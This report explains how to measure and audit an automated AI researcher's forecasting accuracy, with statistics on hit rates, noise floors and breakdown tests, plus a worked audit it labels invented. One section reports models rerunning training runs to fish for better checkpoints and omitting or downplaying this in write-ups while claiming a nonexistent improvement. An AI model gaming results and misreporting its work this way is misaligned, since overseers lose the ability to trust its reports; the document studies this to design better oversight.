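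They also tested the system on 33 pairs of unpublished ideas. Other researchers had spent over 100 hours implementing each idea. The system got 21 pairs right (63.6%), and coin tossing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The difference from the 77% on the main test is also inconclusive, with a two-sided *p*-value between 0.07 and 0.11 depending on the approximation. The 95% confidence interval for the hit rate on unpublished ideas runs from 47% to 78%, which includes both chance level and the main-test result.

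There is still reason to expect some decline. Published papers mostly describe methods that worked, whereas researchers tried the unpublished ideas before anyone knew whether they would work. An automated researcher's own proposals are more like the unpublished ideas.

The comparison with human experts was also small, covering 45 pairs of ideas about language processing. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). If their mistakes were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. But the scoring favoured the humans, who answered each pair once. The system answered twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and the researchers counted inconsistent answers as wrong.

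The hit rate also depended on the mix of questions. The researchers used a language model to find 289 features that might lead the system to favour an idea, such as being more specialised. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the winner had more of the feature and 68.5% on pairs where it didn't. If an automated researcher moved on to questions of the second kind, its hit rate could fall by several percentage points even if the system hadn't changed.

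### Why an untrained model scored below 50%

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* used 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. Training on most of them raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 20.1% to 77.1% on the 869 test pairs. GPT-5 scored 61.1%.

This low score comes from the same rule about swapped answers. A model that tosses a coin each time will pick the winner in both orders only 25% of the time. Many language models also favour whichever idea comes first, or whichever comes second. If a model knows nothing about the ideas and picks the first one with probability *q*, its chance of being right both times is

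$$q(1-q),$$

which is never above 25%. A model that picked the same position 72% of the time would score 20.1%. On a second set of pairs the untrained model scored 3.6%, which is what one would expect from a preference of about 96%. Its score therefore doesn't mean that it was worse than a coin toss at judging ideas.

The rule also affects the 2025 study's claim that untrained models do no better than random guessing. GPT-4.1 scored about 51% before training, but chance is 50% only for a guesser who always gives the same answer in both orders. Likewise, 21 out of 33 is somewhat better evidence of skill than the coin-toss calculation suggests. A record with one answer per pair has a chance level of 50%, so its hit rate isn't directly comparable with these figures.

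Training helped much less on unfamiliar material. The second set contained 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, with results from 2024 or later. The trained model scored 45.7% on this set, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. On the 2025 study's test pairs, the trained model scored 63.4%, and the best variant, trained to reason before answering, reached 67.5%. The 77.1% came from test pairs that share leaderboards and publication years with the training data, so it measures performance on familiar kinds of questions more than the ability to predict new research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns more generally that good scores on forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to real forecasting, and that researchers rely too heavily on the stated end dates of models' training data.

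### Predicting the size of an effect

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models predict the score that each experiment would produce, because choosing between two ideas doesn't require estimating how much either would help. They used eight past competitions from the data science site Kaggle, including ones on predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Three language models proposed and implemented changes to a middling solution for each competition, which produced 288 ideas, 269 of them with usable results.

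Five models then predicted the new score for each idea, given the task, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the exact change to the code. To combine the tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation of all the changes on that task. Their main measure was $R^2$, the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes. The last column below is calculated from the two before it:

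| Model | Right direction | $R^2$ | Slope of predictions on outcomes | Slope of outcomes on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.6 |

The best model's predictions explained about half of the variance in outcomes. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and Kimi K3 about 0.5.

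This doesn't mean that the models should have predicted larger changes, although Bansal and colleagues treat it as a systematic error. They regressed the predictions on the outcomes, and in that regression even an ideal forecaster's slope is only as high as its $R^2$. An ideal forecaster with an $R^2$ of 0.49, the same as Opus 5.5's, would have a slope of 0.49, while Opus 5.5's slope is 0.61. Regressing the outcomes on the predictions, as Mincer and Zarnowitz did, gives a slope equal to $R^2$ divided by the published slope, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.8 for Opus 5.5. Each extra standard deviation in its predictions therefore went with only about 0.8 in the outcomes. By this standard, all five models predicted changes that were too large, and anyone using the predictions would do better to shrink them.

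The figures for direction also need a baseline. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and the other half to make it worse while still being changes a competent researcher might propose. Ideas meant to help did so 88% of the time when Fable 5.1 proposed them but only 52% when Kimi K3 did, and between 15 and 27% of those meant to harm helped instead. A forecaster who knew only whether each idea was meant to help or harm would have predicted the direction correctly about 74% of the time. Opus 5.5 did better than that without being told, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did slightly worse.

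An automated researcher normally proposes only changes it expects to help, so its results will vary less than those in this study. That would probably lower $R^2$ even if its judgement were just as good.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. For Opus 5.5, $R^2$ was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. For GPT-6 Astra, it ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. These figures are rough because each task had only about 34 ideas. Assuming normally distributed data, a 95% interval for the dog-breed result runs from about 0.13 to 0.63, but chance is still unlikely to explain the difference between 0.39 and 0.94. An automated researcher's accuracy could therefore change sharply just because it moves to a new task.

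Other factors mattered less. More reasoning raised $R^2$ for the three strongest models (from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5) but not for the other two. Models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas. When Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 implemented the same 66 ideas on three tasks, 58 of the pairs of results differed by at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

Imperfect predictions like these can still be useful for choosing experiments. If predictions and outcomes are roughly normally distributed, the idea a model ranks highest will on average achieve $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's advantage over an average one. For Opus 5.5, this is 70%. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), using predictions to decide which candidates to run raised a research agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711. Adding small pilot experiments raised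 it to 0.729.

### Measuring the noise floor

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they couldn't tell how much of the unexplained variance came from the models' poor predictions rather than from random variation between runs. Training involves random choices, so rerunning the same experiment gives a slightly different score. Even someone who knew the true average result would therefore have some prediction error, which is called the noise floor.

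Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly measured how well AI systems predict experimental results in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems design experiments and learn from the results. The model under test chooses the experiments, and a separate, fixed model writes the code and runs them. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 of these runs, on four tasks, and had various models predict the score of each experiment. The models could read descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run.

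Their measure of error is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual score, divided by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. An error of 1 therefore means missing by as much as the score typically moved from one experiment to the next. They capped each error at 2 so that a few disasters couldn't dominate the average. The results give a scale from naive forecasting to the best possible:

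| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Best models, approximately | 0.41 |
| Noise floor | 0.211 |

The floor was estimated by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. This estimate is a lower bound because it leaves out variation in how the coding model might implement the same description.

Jaffe and Sherburn report that models have closed half of the gap between repeating the last score and the noise floor, the source of the 0.41 figure. The share is about 43% if the gap is measured from the better of the two naive forecasts. The average error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

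Independent errors add up in squares, so if they are roughly normal, a noise floor of 0.211 accounts for only about a quarter of the squared error when the average error is 0.41. Removing all the noise would lower the average error only to about 0.35, and most of the remaining error comes from the predictions themselves.

The noise floor differs between settings, so measuring it requires reruns in each one. Wang and colleagues retrained and tested the starting model for a mathematics task 21 times, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.586 percentage points. If the noise is normal, even a perfect forecaster would miss by about 0.47 points on average. Their best predictions missed by 0.91 points.

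AI systems don't always do such reruns themselves. In the *TasteVal* transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. The strongest human researchers measured the spread between runs in their first experiment and later ignored improvements smaller than that spread.

### Faster progress from December 2025

*TasteVal* also measures how efficiently a model uses experiments. Its compute multiplier is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. Across frontier models released since 2023, this multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). The best model, Opus 5.5, reached 2.3.

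Jaffe and Sherburn dated the break by testing for one at each model's release, much as the sup-Wald test searches a series of forecast losses. The evidence was strongest for 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 (*p* < 0.001). The exact date is uncertain, since repeating the search on resampled data picked that day 48% of the time and usually a nearby release otherwise.

The models' final scores doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break (*p* = 0.12). This may differ from the efficiency result because scores rise more slowly as a run goes on, so a model with a small lead in score can need much less computing time to reach a given result. Opus 5.5 finished only 14% ahead of the experts, measured from a naive solution, despite its much larger advantage in efficiency. The break in efficiency is therefore good evidence that models now reach a given result with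 fewer resources, but weaker evidence of a sudden improvement in research ability.

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted the prediction errors with a single smooth curve, so their analysis doesn't show that models suddenly became better at prediction. Each point in both trends is a different model, so neither trend shows how one system's accuracy changes while it works. But a company that replaces the model inside its automated researcher should expect the researcher's track record to shift on the date of the change.

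### Learning from past experiments

An automated researcher's predictions could improve as it accumulates results. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving a language model records of earlier experiments. They measured accuracy with the Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted ranking of experiments with the actual one and equals 1 when they match perfectly.

Records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. The correlation rose in all five settings tested, which ranged from training language models to making them run faster. In one of these settings, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models. The worst model with records (0.64) ranked experiments slightly better than the best model without them (0.62). Without records, raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 5 from the lowest level to the highest only increased its correlation from 0.61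 to 0.65.

Records from other settings helped less. In each of five tests, the model received 244 records from four settings and predicted 71 experiments in a fifth:

| New setting | Without records | With records | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.72 | 0.78 | −0.07 to 0.18 |
| Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.002 to 0.17 |
| Marin | 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.05 to 0.24 |
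| Nanochat | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.04 to 0.27 |

The average rose from 0.628 to 0.729. Two of the five intervals include zero, but all five gains are positive, so some transfer seems likely. All five settings involve training similar small language models, so the results provide little evidence about transfer between more distant fields. For OLMo3-190M, the records improved the ranking but slightly increased the average error in the predicted gains, so the choice of loss can determine whether a forecaster seems to have improved.

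The benefit also depended on interpreting the records. The statistical method that misjudged the Muon variant had a correlation of 0.36 in new settings, much lower than that of a language model with no records.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, found a similar benefit in a different task, predicting the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Their benchmark contains 682 real runs. Adding related runs to the prompt reduced the error on loss curves by 39%. But no method reliably predicted which runs would fail, and those are the runs a researcher would most want to stop early.

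These results make a steady hit rate harder to interpret. A system that learns from its own results should improve if the questions stay equally hard, so a flat hit rate could mean that something else has got worse. Moving to a new setting can also make older records less useful and lower the hit rate.

### The lack of live records

Each of these studies tests fixed models on a set of questions, usually after the experiments have finished. None follows one system's predictions as it works, so they can't show how often accuracy drifts, how quickly it falls, or how strongly one miss predicts the next. No published study seems to have followed a system this way. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) recommends freezing and timestamping forecasts before the results exist, but leaves this to a future version of its benchmark.

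In a small test in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 with web search predicted 79 benchmark scores from 52 newly released papers before search engines had indexed the papers. Its average error was 14.1 points, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the true scores. Using unindexed papers reduces the risk that the model had already seen the answers, but the test covers only one collection period and only other people's experiments.

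The nearest thing to a continuous record comes from Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. They gave a single AI agent the task of improving an image-recognition model, and over ten weeks it tested more than 100 ideas in sequence. They counted an idea as a success if it beat the best design so far:

| Phase | Ideas | Image collection | Success rate |
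|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | CIFAR-10 | 36% |
| 1b | 25 | CIFAR-10 | 38% |
| 2 | 32 | CIFAR-100 | 32% |
| 3 | 18 | ImageNet | 12% |

Only two of the 18 ideas in the last phase succeeded. If the true success rate had stayed at about 35%, two or fewer successes would happen about 2% of the time, so the decline is probably real. But the last phase used a much harder collection of images, and every success raised the standard for the next idea, so the decline doesn't show that the agent's judgement got worse.

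Safdar and Saadeldin plot the success rate over the agent's latest ten ideas. If the true rate is 35%, this figure has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so large swings are normal. The agent wrote down its reasons before each experiment but didn't have to predict the result in numbers, so we can see how often its ideas worked but not whether it knew in advance which ones would.

Predictions may get worse during a long run. *Rehearse* (2026), which studies an agent that ranks its candidate experiments before running one, describes a "confidence cliff" in which the agent's judgements about what to try next become firmer but less reliable as it accumulates successes. A hit rate alone could miss this growing overconfidence, but it would show up in the calibration of the agent's stated probabilities.

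The predictions needed for a live record may not be hard to obtain. In one *TasteVal* variant, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) or the current experiment had finished. They found in the transcripts that the model often wrote down numerical predictions of results in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early.

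## Auditing an automated researcher's hit rate

If an automated researcher already writes down what it expects from each experiment, building a track record is mostly bookkeeping. The audit described here is a proposal, and its worked example is invented. Several groups use parts of the procedure, but none seems to have published a complete audit.

For every experiment that the system considers, the record should contain:

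- the prediction and its probability, logged before the run starts
- the rule for deciding whether the prediction was a hit
- a benchmark's prediction on the same item
- the version of the model, with its prompt and tools
- whether the experiment ran, and what chance it had of running
- the date by which a result is due
- the result, and who or what judged it

The agents in *Automating ML for Science* (2026) keep part of such a record. Before each top-tier experiment, they register a hypothesis, the metrics and an estimate of the running time. The record in Smith's *The Little Scientist* (2026) is closer to complete. Smith's agent wrote algorithms that find recurring patterns in DNA, and it had to submit a predicted range for its next score before writing any code. A validator outside the agent's reach then computed the score, and a log recorded both the prediction and the score.

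Smith compared five versions of the agent that made these predictions. The score fell inside the predicted range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version. In four of the five, most of the wrong predictions were too high. The predictions didn't improve during a run. A version without the prediction step did no worse at finding algorithms, so the reason to log predictions is to let someone check the researcher.

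OpenAI has reported measures of activity instead. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter and sorts its coding agents' work into six phases of research. These numbers measure how much research is done, but not whether anyone predicted the results correctly.

### Deciding what counts as a hit

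A measured hit rate can depend more on the rule for counting hits than on the forecaster's skill. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The same runs gave an estimate of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. An auditor who chose the rule after seeing the results could similarly choose among very different hit rates.

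A rule based only on whether the score went up or down can also be unreliable when the change is small. Bansal and colleagues found that many ideas barely changed the score, and the direction of these changes may have depended on how the data was split between training and testing. Leaving such ideas out raised the accuracy of all five models. A researcher that moves from bold changes to small ones will therefore seem to get worse under this rule, even if its judgement is the same. It is better to allow three outcomes (better, worse and no clear difference) and use the spread between reruns to set the boundaries between them.

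The rule should also specify the number of reruns. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports scores from 200 runs of each solution, which makes the standard error about 14 times smaller than for a single run. That is only practical when runs are short. For longer experiments, the auditor might use three runs and a wider "no clear difference" band.

When an experiment has several results, the rule has to combine them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* counted an idea as the winner if it did better on most of the benchmarks, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. A live record should at least include the number of dropped cases, since a growing share of ties would suggest that the candidates are becoming harder to tell apart.

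A predicted range needs a stated probability too. A 50% success rate shows overconfidence if the researcher meant its ranges to contain the result 80% of the time, but is fine if it meant them to contain the result half the time. Without a stated probability, the researcher could also improve its record just by giving wider ranges.

The auditor has similar freedom to shape the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns about optional stopping, outcome switching and selective reporting in studies that use AI agents as participants. All three could distort an audit, so the auditor should preregister the test, the threshold and the number of predictions.

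### Why the predictor shouldn't judge the result

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Neither came close to matching a recent human method that they hadn't seen. Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training).

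Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's write-up left them out. Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but Owen and Bye found none. If Fable 5 had predicted success and then judged its own result, the record would show a hit instead of a miss.

The best of ten runs of an unchanged method will score, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true score. On the mathematics task that Wang and colleagues reran 21 times, noise alone would raise the best of ten runs by 0.9 percentage points.

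The judge also has to decide which parts of a result count. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. When Owen and Bye allowed for slower training and excluded the out-of-scope improvements, the figure fell to 15%.

Jaffe and Sherburn separate these roles in *TasteVal*, where a second model runs the experiments and reports the results. The model under test sees only validation-set scores, and its final result depends on test-set scores it never sees. Afterwards, an AI auditor reads the transcripts and logs for rule-breaking, and Jaffe and Sherburn check everything it flags. The auditor flagged no official submissions from the current frontier models. These models may cheat less in this setting because they have fewer opportunities, so the result doesn't show that they would judge themselves fairly.

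AI systems could take over much of the checking. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that the share of errors AI checkers catch in policy evaluation papers rose from around 30% to 99% in about eighteen months. This is encouraging, but policy papers differ from training runs, and a checker that finds nearly every error may also flag correct work.

Better checkers also make old and new results harder to compare. In February 2026, the best checkers still missed one error in six, so switching to the July version partway through a record would turn some apparent hits into misses. The auditor should log the checker's version and use each new version to recheck a sample of old results.

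Even honest labelling mistakes can make an automated researcher appear to get worse when it hasn't. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, human checkers reviewed the AI-extracted results in four rounds, and the share of labels they found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%. The most common mistake was about whether a higher or lower score was better. For example, a high attack success rate is good in a paper about attacks but bad in one about defences. If a researcher is truly right 78% of the time, its measured hit rate will be 76.6% when 2.5% of the labels are wrong and 71.8% when 11% are wrong, so careless labelling alone could lower the measured rate by almost five points.

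### A baseline for a model with no in-sample fit

A language model's judgement has no in-sample loss, so the auditor needs another baseline for the breakdown test. The main candidates are past experiments with known results and a first batch of live predictions.

Using past experiments avoids the expense of running new ones, but the model's training data may include their results. During Epoch AI's test, new models came out before Owen and Bye had finished their write-up, and these models had probably been trained on the paper describing the human method. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation.

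Remembered answers make the baseline too high, so the live predictions seem to show a breakdown. If a model remembers 20% of past results and predicts 70% of the others correctly, its baseline hit rate will be 76%. Its hit rate on new experiments will be 70%, even though its predictive skill hasn't changed. With 400 past cases and 150 live predictions, a breakdown test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about 42% of the time.

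The auditor could use only experiments published after the model's training data ended. This reduces the risk that the model remembers the results, but the sample is still skewed toward successes because published ideas mostly worked. It also leaves fewer usable cases each time a newer model replaces the old one.

A first batch of live predictions avoids both problems. The results can't be in the model's training data because they don't exist yet, and the questions come from the researcher's actual work. But at 65 hours of computing per experiment, as in the records of Wang and colleagues, 400 baseline cases would take 26,000 hours, and monitoring couldn't start until they were complete.

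The company also has to collect this batch after choosing the system, rather than reuse the results of the trial that led to the choice. Suppose it tries five models on 100 predictions each and deploys the one with the highest hit rate. If all five have a true hit rate of 75% and their mistakes are independent, the winner will average about 80% in the trial. It will then seem to get about five points worse once deployed.

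Other people's unpublished research is another possible source of questions. In a shadow evaluation, AI agents work on research questions from papers that aren't public yet, and the papers' authors grade the answers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes plans to run these evaluations regularly. There are currently far too few questions to estimate a hit rate, but the same setup could be used to test predictions against answers that no model has seen.

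A live batch is probably the best choice, with past experiments as a rough preliminary check. Using a live batch also simplifies the test, because nobody chose the model's parameters to minimise the baseline losses. The fixed-scheme formula therefore applies without the correction for overfitting.

### Experiments that never run

If an automated researcher wrongly rejects a good idea, nobody runs the experiment, and the mistake never enters the record.

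*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to predict what a machine learning program will print when it runs, including error messages and the final score. An agent uses these predictions to choose between candidate programs. In one mode, it runs the chosen program only if the model's confidence is low or the model predicts a new best score, and it never runs a program that the model predicts will exceed the time limit. A wrong timeout prediction would therefore go unnoticed. The model is also less accurate when its confidence is low, so selecting those predictions for checking would make it look less accurate than it is.

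Ko and colleagues avoided this by evaluating the model on 1,700 programs with known results, regardless of what it predicted. The predicted output matched the real one for 77.9% of them. In live use, the auditor can do something similar by running a random 5% of the rejected ideas and counting each one 20 times.

For example, suppose a researcher considers 1,000 ideas, expects 100 of them to succeed and runs those. Sixty do succeed, so the hit rate on the experiments it chose is 60%. The auditor then runs 45 of the 900 rejected ideas, and nine of these succeed:

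| Ideas | Run | Successes | Weight | Estimated successes | Estimated correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, 100 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Rejected, 900 | 45 | 9 | 20 | 180 | 720 |
| All 1,000 | 145 | 69 | – | 240 | 780 |

The hit rate over all the ideas is about 78%. Yet the researcher found only about a quarter of the successful ideas, and no one could have known this from the 100 experiments it chose to run.

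These estimates are rough. With nine successes in 45 runs, the 95% interval for the number of missed successes is roughly 100 to 300. By a standard rule of thumb, the 145 weighted results contain about as much information as 55 equally weighted ones. The auditor should therefore report accepted and rejected ideas separately and not treat the 78% as if it came from 1,000 results.

A random number generator has to pick the 5%, because the researcher could choose the ideas most likely to fail. The auditor may also run a larger share of the ideas that the researcher nearly accepted, but must then weight each result by one divided by the idea's chance of selection.

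The extra experiments take computing time but perhaps little labour. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an automated system that could implement a large fraction of the ideas proposed by leading language models. Some ideas will still be too hard to implement, and the auditor should count these rather than replace them with easier ones.

### Late results and easy questions

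Failed experiments often finish before successful ones. Ko and colleagues note that a failing program usually crashes within seconds, whereas a successful one trains to the end. Suppose a researcher predicts that each of 100 programs will run successfully, and 80 do. After the first minute, the record might contain 20 results, all misses, even though the hit rate will be 80% when all the programs have finished a week later.

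The solution is to group predictions by the date the experiment started, and to score a group only after all its results are due. An estimate of the running time, like the one that agents register in *Automating ML for Science*, helps to set the due date. The rule also has to cover runs that are unfinished by then and runs the researcher cancelled. Otherwise a researcher could avoid a miss by stopping an experiment that was going badly.

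A researcher can raise its hit rate without any skill by making easy predictions. *Part III*, an online account of AI research agents, describes a run of autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits a training script and keeps the changes that help. Only 20 of the first 700 experiments produced a change worth keeping, so anyone who always predicted "not worth keeping" would have been right 97% of the time. If a researcher is right on 60% of its hard questions, adding an equal number of such easy predictions raises its hit rate to almost 79%.

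Scoring a benchmark on the same items shows how much easy questions inflate the hit rate, because the benchmark gets those right as well. The benchmark should be simple but strong. Ko and colleagues tested how often different methods could predict a program's final score to within 5%. A large language model without special training succeeded 18.6% of the time, copying the score of the most similar earlier program worked 55.6% of the time, and their own model reached 78.1%. Their model's lead is almost 60 points over the language model without special training, but only about 22 over the copying rule.

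An auditor who controls the questions can also remove clues that would help a model guess. In one of its tests of automated researchers, Anthropic balanced the right and wrong answers to coding problems at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess the answer from how hard the problem looked.

Rewarding the researcher for a high hit rate would be unwise. Smith warns that judging an agent on its predictions gives it a second target, which may be unrelated to the quality of its work. The simplest way to hit that target would be to predict the obvious. The auditor should choose which predictions count, preferably at random from all those the researcher makes in its ordinary work.

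Questions also get harder as a project goes on. Smith's agent made 17 improvements in about 64 evaluated attempts. It found its best algorithm at run 52 and made no further progress in the remaining 448 runs. A record from such a project can mislead in either direction, because improvements get harder to find and it gets easier to predict that the next attempt will fail.

To tell harder questions from worse judgement, the auditor could draw 600 questions at random from one pool, use 400 for the baseline, and hold back the other 200 to spread over the following months. The two groups are equally hard on average, so harder questions can't explain a lower hit rate on the 200 held back. This works only if the researcher doesn't see the answers in the meantime, including through new training data or the results of closely related experiments.

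### When the model changes

A good track record for one model is weak evidence about its successor. Prime Intellect, a company that tested several models as automated researchers, found that they differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results.

At ten results a week, 124 predictions take about twelve weeks. The efficiency of the best models on *TasteVal* has recently been doubling in about the same time, so a company may want to replace the model just when its record becomes long enough to test.

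Making a prediction takes far fewer resources than running an experiment, so the company can keep asking the old version for predictions after the new one takes over. Both versions then have a record on the same items, and the company can use the loss differences to tell which is more accurate. The old version's predictions also link the new record to the earlier baseline. This only works if the company can still run the old model with its original prompt and tools. Changes to the prompt or tools can matter as much as a change of model, so the company should start a new record after those too.

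### How many predictions an audit needs

Suppose that the normal hit rate $p_0$ is known exactly and the auditor wants to detect a fall to $p_1$. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the number of independent live predictions is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 75% to 65% takes about 124 predictions. Detecting a fall to 70% takes about 480, because halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number needed.

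In practice, the normal hit rate comes from a baseline of limited size, which adds its own sampling error:

| Fall in hit rate | Baseline known exactly | 400 baseline cases | Baseline as large as the live sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 55% | 32 | 36 | 70 |
| 75% to 65% | 124 | 190 | 260 |
| 75% to 70% | 480 | Not possible | 985 |

With 400 baseline cases, the power to detect a five-point fall never gets much above 70%, however many live predictions follow. A company that wants to detect such small changes needs a larger baseline.

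Related predictions raise these numbers further. If one project produces ten predictions, they may all go wrong for the same reason. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between misses in the same group, the variance of the hit rate is 1.9 times as large as it would be with independent misses. Detecting a fall from 75% to 65% would then take about 236 predictions instead of 124, even with an exactly known baseline. Taking one prediction from each of many projects is more informative than taking many from a few.

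All these figures are for a single planned test. An auditor who wants to check the record every week should use an e-process or Page's cumulative sum instead.

### An invented audit

Imagine a company whose automated researcher predicts which of two changes to a training setup will work better. The company draws comparisons at random and runs both changes, so every prediction in the sample gets a result. A separate team judges the results by a rule fixed in advance. The benchmark is an older language model, which the company has kept unchanged along with its prompt. The baseline consists of the first 400 live predictions, and the audit covers the next 150:

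| | Baseline, 400 cases | Live, 150 cases | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's hit rate | 76.0% | 65.3% | −10.7 |
| Benchmark's hit rate | 64.0% | 54.0% | −10.0 |
| Researcher's lead | 12.0 points | 11.3 points | −0.7 |
| Researcher's average stated probability | 76% | 74% | −2 |

The researcher was right 304 times in the baseline and 98 times in the live sample. Its average loss rose from 0.240 to 0.347, so the average surprise loss is 0.107. Following Giacomini and Rossi, the auditor measures the variance of all 550 losses around their common average, which gives 0.197. The fixed-scheme statistic is then

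$$t = \frac{\sqrt{150} \times 0.107}{\sqrt{0.197 \times (1 + 150/400)}} \approx 2.5.$$

(Estimating the variance separately for the two periods gives 2.4.) The test statistic is well above the critical value of 1.645, so the test finds a breakdown. If the losses are correlated, the result holds as long as the long-run variance is less than about 2.3 times the ordinary variance.

The same calculation gives 2.1 for the benchmark, so the benchmark has broken down too. The benchmark is a frozen model, so its judgement can't have changed. The most likely explanation is that the questions became harder or the judging became stricter. The researcher's lead over the benchmark hardly moved, which also suggests that the researcher's judgement is as good as before. Without this comparison, the company might have decided to replace the researcher.

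The data give only a rough estimate of how the lead changed. If the two systems chose different answers in about 40% of cases, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −12 to +11 points, so the researcher might have lost its whole lead or almost doubled it. With the same 400 baseline cases, the company would need about 560 live predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drop in the lead.

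An old model may also do badly on new topics because its training data ended earlier, so both hit rates could fall, but for different reasons. A set of reserve questions would help to check this, as would a second benchmark, such as a rule that copies the result of the most similar past experiment.

Next, the auditor should check which kinds of questions the researcher faced. Suppose that 80% of the baseline comparisons involved familiar setups, where the researcher was right 80% of the time, and 20% involved new ones, where it was right 60% of the time. If the live sample was half familiar and half new, the expected hit rate would fall from 76% to 70% even if the researcher's judgement had not changed. The change in mix would then explain six of the 10.7 points, and the remainder is small enough to be chance.

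The stated probabilities are a clearer problem. In the live sample, the researcher gave an average probability of 74% but was right 65.3% of the time, about 2.4 standard errors lower. It seems not to have lowered its probabilities enough as the questions became harder.

### Responding to the result

In this case, the company should first have the current judge reassess a sample of baseline results. If the new verdicts match the original ones, the company can keep the researcher but lower the researcher's stated probabilities for the new kinds of questions. It should also budget for more failed experiments. Replacing the researcher with the benchmark would make the choices worse.

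Other combinations of results call for different responses:

| Researcher's hit rate | Benchmark's hit rate | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls as much | Harder questions or stricter judging | Check the judge, then correct the probabilities |
| Falls | Steady | Worse judgement | Return to the previous version and look for recent changes |
| Steady | Rises | Easier questions that hide worse judgement | Check with reserve questions before trusting the hit rate |
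| Steady | Falls | Better judgement on harder questions | Keep the researcher and collect a new baseline |

The third case is visible only in a comparison with the benchmark, because the researcher's own losses stay the same. A test for a change in the loss differences can detect it, but the test would probably need a long record, because the estimate of the lead in the invented audit was imprecise.

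If the researcher's judgement seems to have worsened, its rejections are less trustworthy too. The company could then run a random 20% of the rejected ideas instead of 5%, and weight each result by five instead of 20. This would show sooner whether the researcher is discarding good ideas. It would also let some of those ideas succeed while the company looks for the cause.
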